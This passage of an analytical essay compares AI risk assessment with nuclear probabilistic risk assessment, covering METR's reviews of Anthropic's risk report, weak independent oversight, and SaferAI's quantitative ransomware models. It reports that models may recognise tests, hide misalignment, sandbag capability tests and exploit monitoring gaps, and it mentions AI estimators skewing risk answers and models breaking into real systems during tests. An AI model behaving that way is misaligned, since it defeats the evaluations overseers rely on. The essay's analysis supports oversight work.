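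METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

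The reviewers had thus accepted the conclusion but not most of the argument for it. The part they accepted, that the model isn't capable enough to do much harm, won't last, because Anthropic is working hard to build a more capable successor and will soon have one. A plant that relies on a thick containment building doesn't have this problem, since the building will still be there next year.

The argument's claims also share a weakness, much as the same neglect can disable both pumps. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged its models might recognise tests more often than researchers think. Such a model might hide its misalignment, deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities ("sandbag"), and understand its monitoring well enough to find the gaps. One flaw could therefore weaken the claims about alignment, capabilities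 and safeguards together. It could even weaken METR's reason for agreeing, since estimates of what a model can do also come partly from tests.

Unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, METR challenged the work it reviewed, so it can hardly be accused of confirmation bias in Anthropic's favour. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the text. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

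### Stable designs, outside reviewers and a veto

Design rules, layers of protection and safety cases can all work without a trustworthy estimate of total risk. But they need a design that stays the same long enough for people to examine it, reviewers who don't depend on the developer, and someone with the power to reject it.

AI development doesn't have the first of these. Both of METR's autumn reviews appeared more than three months after the date they covered. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Even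 OpenAI's old rate was very fast by the standards of reactors. Isolation and monitoring can stay the same from one model to the next, which is a good reason to apply the strictest rules to them. Somebody would still have to check that safeguards built for a weaker model can contain a stronger one.

Independent review happens on the companies' terms. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. In November, METR had far more access, including 11 weeks with internal data for a related study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from that study, saying the evidence could help competitors. Mother Jones reports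 that one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR now requires people in that position to step aside.

Anthropic has since promised six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Mother Jones judges the arrangement far less independent than bank examination, the comparison Anthropic itself uses, because the company's policies still determine who gets in. There also aren't many people who can do this work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

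The power to block an AI advance or release lies mostly inside the companies. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's safety policy gives senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto big advances in capability. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and the current version drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he also says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February and held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber attacks. If so, someone at Anthropic did block a general release for four months, at a real cost to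 the company.

An internal veto depends on the culture around it, as the Nimrod's safety case did. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He wrote in a statement, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. thezvi adds that people determined to game a rule will find a way, so rules achieve little without a strong safety culture.

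A nuclear regulator can step in when that culture fails. In 1987, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that its operators had been sleeping on duty. It didn't have to calculate how their sleeping affected the core damage frequency. No US agency has a comparable general power over AI models, though Amodei has called for the government to be able to block their release.

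## Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

A government that could block the release of an AI model would have to set a limit on acceptable risk and then estimate whether a particular model exceeds it. Three groups of researchers have proposed ways to make that estimate, and some cite the Reactor Safety Study as a precedent. Their risk models show which of the old objections to PRA recur when people apply it to AI.

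### Bands and networks

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares assessing a modern AI system to assessing a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". An analyst can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers, look up their failure rates and combine them. A neural network is hard to divide this way, so the paper's method starts from "aspects" of the system: what it can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. The analyst traces how each aspect might lead to harm, then works backwards from the harms to the aspects that would make them possible.

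Instead of exact probabilities, the analyst chooses bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten or more. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | it exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given", so the formula allows for dependence between the steps. But multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their uncertainty. If each of the three is between one in 100 and one in ten, the result is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range reflects the uncertainty better than a figure with four digits, but a regulator whose limit is one in 50,000 can't tell from it whether the risk is below the limit.

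*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to calculate the chance that a threat crosses a set threshold, and uses phishing as its case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box represents something uncertain and arrows run from causes to effects. Each box has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Crossing the threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

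Networks represent shared causes well. If all the steps of a cyber attack depend on one ability, an analyst can draw one box for that ability, with an arrow to each step, so the calculation no longer treats the steps as independent. The network can also include defences.

The tables grow quickly, though. A yes-or-no box with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, all of which somebody has to supply. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in their workshop paper.

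### Building a model of a cyberattack

The most detailed attempt so far comes from researchers at SaferAI and their collaborators. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the team's method to nine kinds of attack.

They started by combining types of attacker, target and attack. This can easily give several hundred combinations, so they worked with four cybersecurity experts to choose nine, ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails to a leading state that steals weapons designs. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

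Next, they broke the damage from each kind of attack into four factors:

annual damage = attacking groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product, because every step the attack needs must succeed. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, lists 14 kinds of step. The experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, so the team avoided the simplest version of the mistake with the two cooling pumps, which is to multiply the chances as if they were independent.

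The third stage was a baseline without AI. For ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files until it pays) aimed at small businesses, the team's best guesses give

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The inputs are rough. Security companies' figures for the mean ransom payment ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, partly because they covered different victims and periods. But the team checked the result. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the people in these ten groups, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, and one estimate of the actual total for 2024 was $813 million. Ransoms are only about a fifth of the modelled damage, and the check relies on a guess about the number of people in the business. Still, few PRAs of rare accidents can be compared with any actual total.

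The team also tested one of its reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. This shows that he was paying attention and could spot a bad number, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

To add AI, the team used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each to measure what an AI model can do. Cybench takes its tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For every factor, it then asked experts what the value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task but none harder.

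Some of the links are weak. Neither benchmark tests an AI's ability to persuade people, so the team used Cybench to estimate the outcome of ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the attackers could encrypt the files. Murray and colleagues admit that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with a best guess and a range, then discuss them with the others and revise them. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the team used human experts for only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small businesses.

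For the other eight risk models, the team used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, simulating five different cybersecurity experts. The team also had it produce estimates for the ransomware model to compare with the human experts' estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacking groups, were as much as 70 per cent lower.

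Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times.

### What the models found

Murray and colleagues give ranges for the ransomware model, based on 100,000 draws from the simulated experts. Each cell shows the 5th percentile, the most likely value and the 95th percentile.

| | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that can do every task in both benchmarks |
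|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 4 – 12 – 58 | 5 – 18 – 64 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 – 215 – 588 | 72 – 250 – 712 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% – 1.6% – 15% | 1.3% – 4.4% – 18% |
| Annual damage | $9m – $103m – $1.7bn | $30m – $196m – $2.9bn |

The most likely damage with late-2025 AI is almost the same as the $102 million without AI, but the two figures aren't comparable because the $102 million came from multiplying best guesses, not from a simulation.

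With late-2025 AI, the top of the range for annual damage is about 200 times the bottom. Even that range may be too narrow, because the human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in places over ten times as much. In the European tests of nuclear PRA, each team's error range was likewise much narrower than the disagreement between teams.

Late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The team had chosen attacks where it expected AI to help, so an increase in most of the models is unsurprising.

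The two decreases were for espionage by a leading state and ransomware aimed at large companies. The simulated experts thought current AI would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. If a baseline includes a small chance of enormous damage and the new estimate leaves it out, the average falls even if nobody thinks AI has made the attackers less dangerous. Part of the decrease is therefore probably an artefact of the narrower ranges, which may also have made some of the seven increases too small.

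Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help set priorities. In 1979, the NRC took much the same view of the Reactor Safety Study. But the AI models' rankings also look unreliable. In many of the models, getting into the victim's network was one of the steps where AI helped most, but in others AI made that step *less* likely to succeed, possibly because of the same artefact.

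### Fifty small questions or one big one

It would be simpler to describe an AI model to the experts and ask how much damage it will do in a year. One critic argued in an online discussion of the nine models that this would probably also be more accurate. The critic said that modelling contributes much more to the estimate in nuclear PRA, where a fault tree combines records of many components in ways that an expert could hardly do by intuition. In the critic's view, multiplying a few guesses about hackers adds much less to what the experts already believed.

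The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree more on the answers, and that older research on expert judgment also supports breaking broad questions into parts. Experts asked one broad question may each picture a different attack. A single overall estimate also doesn't show which step a defender should work on.

The critic answered that agreement on the narrow questions doesn't support the method. If experts agree on every input but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the inputs, and the organisers have settled that for them by choosing a formula. The critic seems right. Murray and colleagues themselves write that splitting a step into specific pathways will inevitably miss possibilities that an expert's overall judgment might have covered. In the German reactor study, the teams that divided tasks most finely also tended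 to miss the most important errors.

The modellers reasonably worry that experts would picture different attacks, but they could address this by describing the attack in the same detail and then asking for the total. This would have added one question for experts who had already agreed to make 50 estimates. The modellers would like to try both approaches and use one to calibrate the other, but say they haven't had the time or money.

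The critic's other objection was that attackers and defenders adjust. If AI doubled the chance of success in the ransomware baseline from 6.4 to 12.8 per cent and nothing else changed, the damage would double to about $205 million. But ransomware would also become more profitable, and if that attracted ten more groups, the damage would reach $410 million. If victims then improved their security enough to bring the success rate back to 6.4 per cent, the damage would fall to $205 million again. The formula produces these results only if somebody changes the inputs by hand.

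The modellers conceded this. They treat the factors as independent, and they think the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. They could link the factors mathematically, but the experts would then have to guess the strength of each link, and bad guesses might do more harm than good. That worry is reasonable, but leaving out a link amounts to guessing that its strength is zero. In the two-pump example, even a beta factor that was off by ten times gave a better answer than assuming independence.

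For loss of control, where an AI system itself escapes its operators' control, the team is now pursuing a much more qualitative approach.

### The seven premises again

Most of the weaknesses in the nine models match one of the premises in the critics' case against PRA.

| Premise | Matching weakness |
|---|---|
| 1. One cause can weaken several safeguards | If tests understate what an AI can do, every model's estimate is too low |
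| 2. The analyst chooses where the accident begins | The attackers start with full access to the AI, so the developer's decisions about safeguards drop out |
| 3. Harm can occur when every component works as intended | Every model needs a human attacker, so harm that nobody intended is left out |
| 4. Management changes the probabilities | Each type of target has a fixed level of security, however its managers behave |
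| 5. Engineers should fix a flaw instead of measuring it | No clear match |
| 6. Old failure rates need stable conditions | The baseline uses figures that are often two or three years old, in a business that changes every year |
| 7. Nobody can list every interaction | Routes that nobody listed get a probability of zero |

Testers may underestimate an AI model's abilities, either because they don't try hard enough to bring them out or because the model deliberately does badly. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other input to the networks, but analysts haven't added it yet.

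Murray and colleagues put a zero in the last row to keep the first version simple. Bayesian networks normally have a "leak" term there to cover causes missing from the diagram, as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row does. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important. Suppose an attacker has two known ways into a computer network, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 19 per cent. If all the unlisted ways together add another independent 10 per cent chance, the total rises to 27 per cent.

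Experts had suggested that AI might lead to entirely new kinds of attack, such as ones in which an AI agent is the attacker. The team discusses these attacks but left them out of its risk models because it thought they were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Within that time, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, with no human attacker involved. The team may still be right about the share of the damage, because ransomware is so costly, but none of the nine risk models covers this kind of incident.

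The fifth premise has no counterpart because the obvious fix, robust safeguards, isn't available. Determined attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, and the developers don't know how to stop them reliably. Murray and colleagues note that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from misuse, which would be better than estimating it.

The list leaves out two other weaknesses. One is using benchmark scores to predict real attacks, although this is close to Crawford's complaint about applying a device's record to a new use. The other is using simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that having AI systems estimate the danger from AI systems is circular, especially if the estimators become capable enough to skew their answers. That problem is specific to AI, but it comes from trying to save money on experts, and a team with a bigger budget could avoid it.

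### Checking the estimates

Jackson and colleagues list validation among the least developed parts of the field. The usual test of a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. There has been no AI catastrophe to compare predictions with, and the models are meant to help prevent one. The specialists at their workshop did not resolve this problem, but they suggested some partial tests.

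An analyst can vary each input to see how much the result changes, or check whether the ranking of causes stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. These tests show where better data would help, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. Another proposal is to build several models on different assumptions and trust the conclusions they share. This works only if the models don't share the same errors, and models that use the same benchmarks and the same few experts probably do.

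Testing one part of a model against an experiment is more promising. In an "uplift study", researchers give a task to people with and without AI and measure the difference. They could then compare the result with what the experts predicted for that step. Such studies may soon be the only way to measure AI's effect. Once most criminals use AI, nobody will be able to observe what attacks look like without it, so the baseline data will become increasingly out of date.

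Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before such studies take place. They also say that one of their models predicts a rise in ransomware attacks per group substantial enough for security companies to notice once AI can do all of BountyBench. The simulated experts expected only a small rise in attempts against small businesses, from about 215 to 250 a year per group, so the outcome could also help show how far to trust their estimates.

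A change in risk is much easier to detect for ransomware than for nuclear meltdowns. The baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year, and if attacks were independent, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 25, so a doubling would be clear within a year. The cause would be harder to identify, because the AI models, the criminals and the defences would all have changed over the same period.

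Jackson and colleagues also suggest that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways that AI could cause harm. A lower bound is useful to a regulator when it is above the legal limit, but one below the limit doesn't show that the AI is safe. For a single type of attack, the cyber estimates may not be lower bounds, because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders never improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

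### What the law asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues write that the code doesn't define these methods and that there is no consensus on what they are.

The Code doesn't require numbers. A separate measure calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they can use figures, words or both. California's SB 53 quantifies the harm, covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. As Jackson and colleagues describe the law, however, a risk need only "plausibly" do so, and the law doesn't assign a probability to that word.
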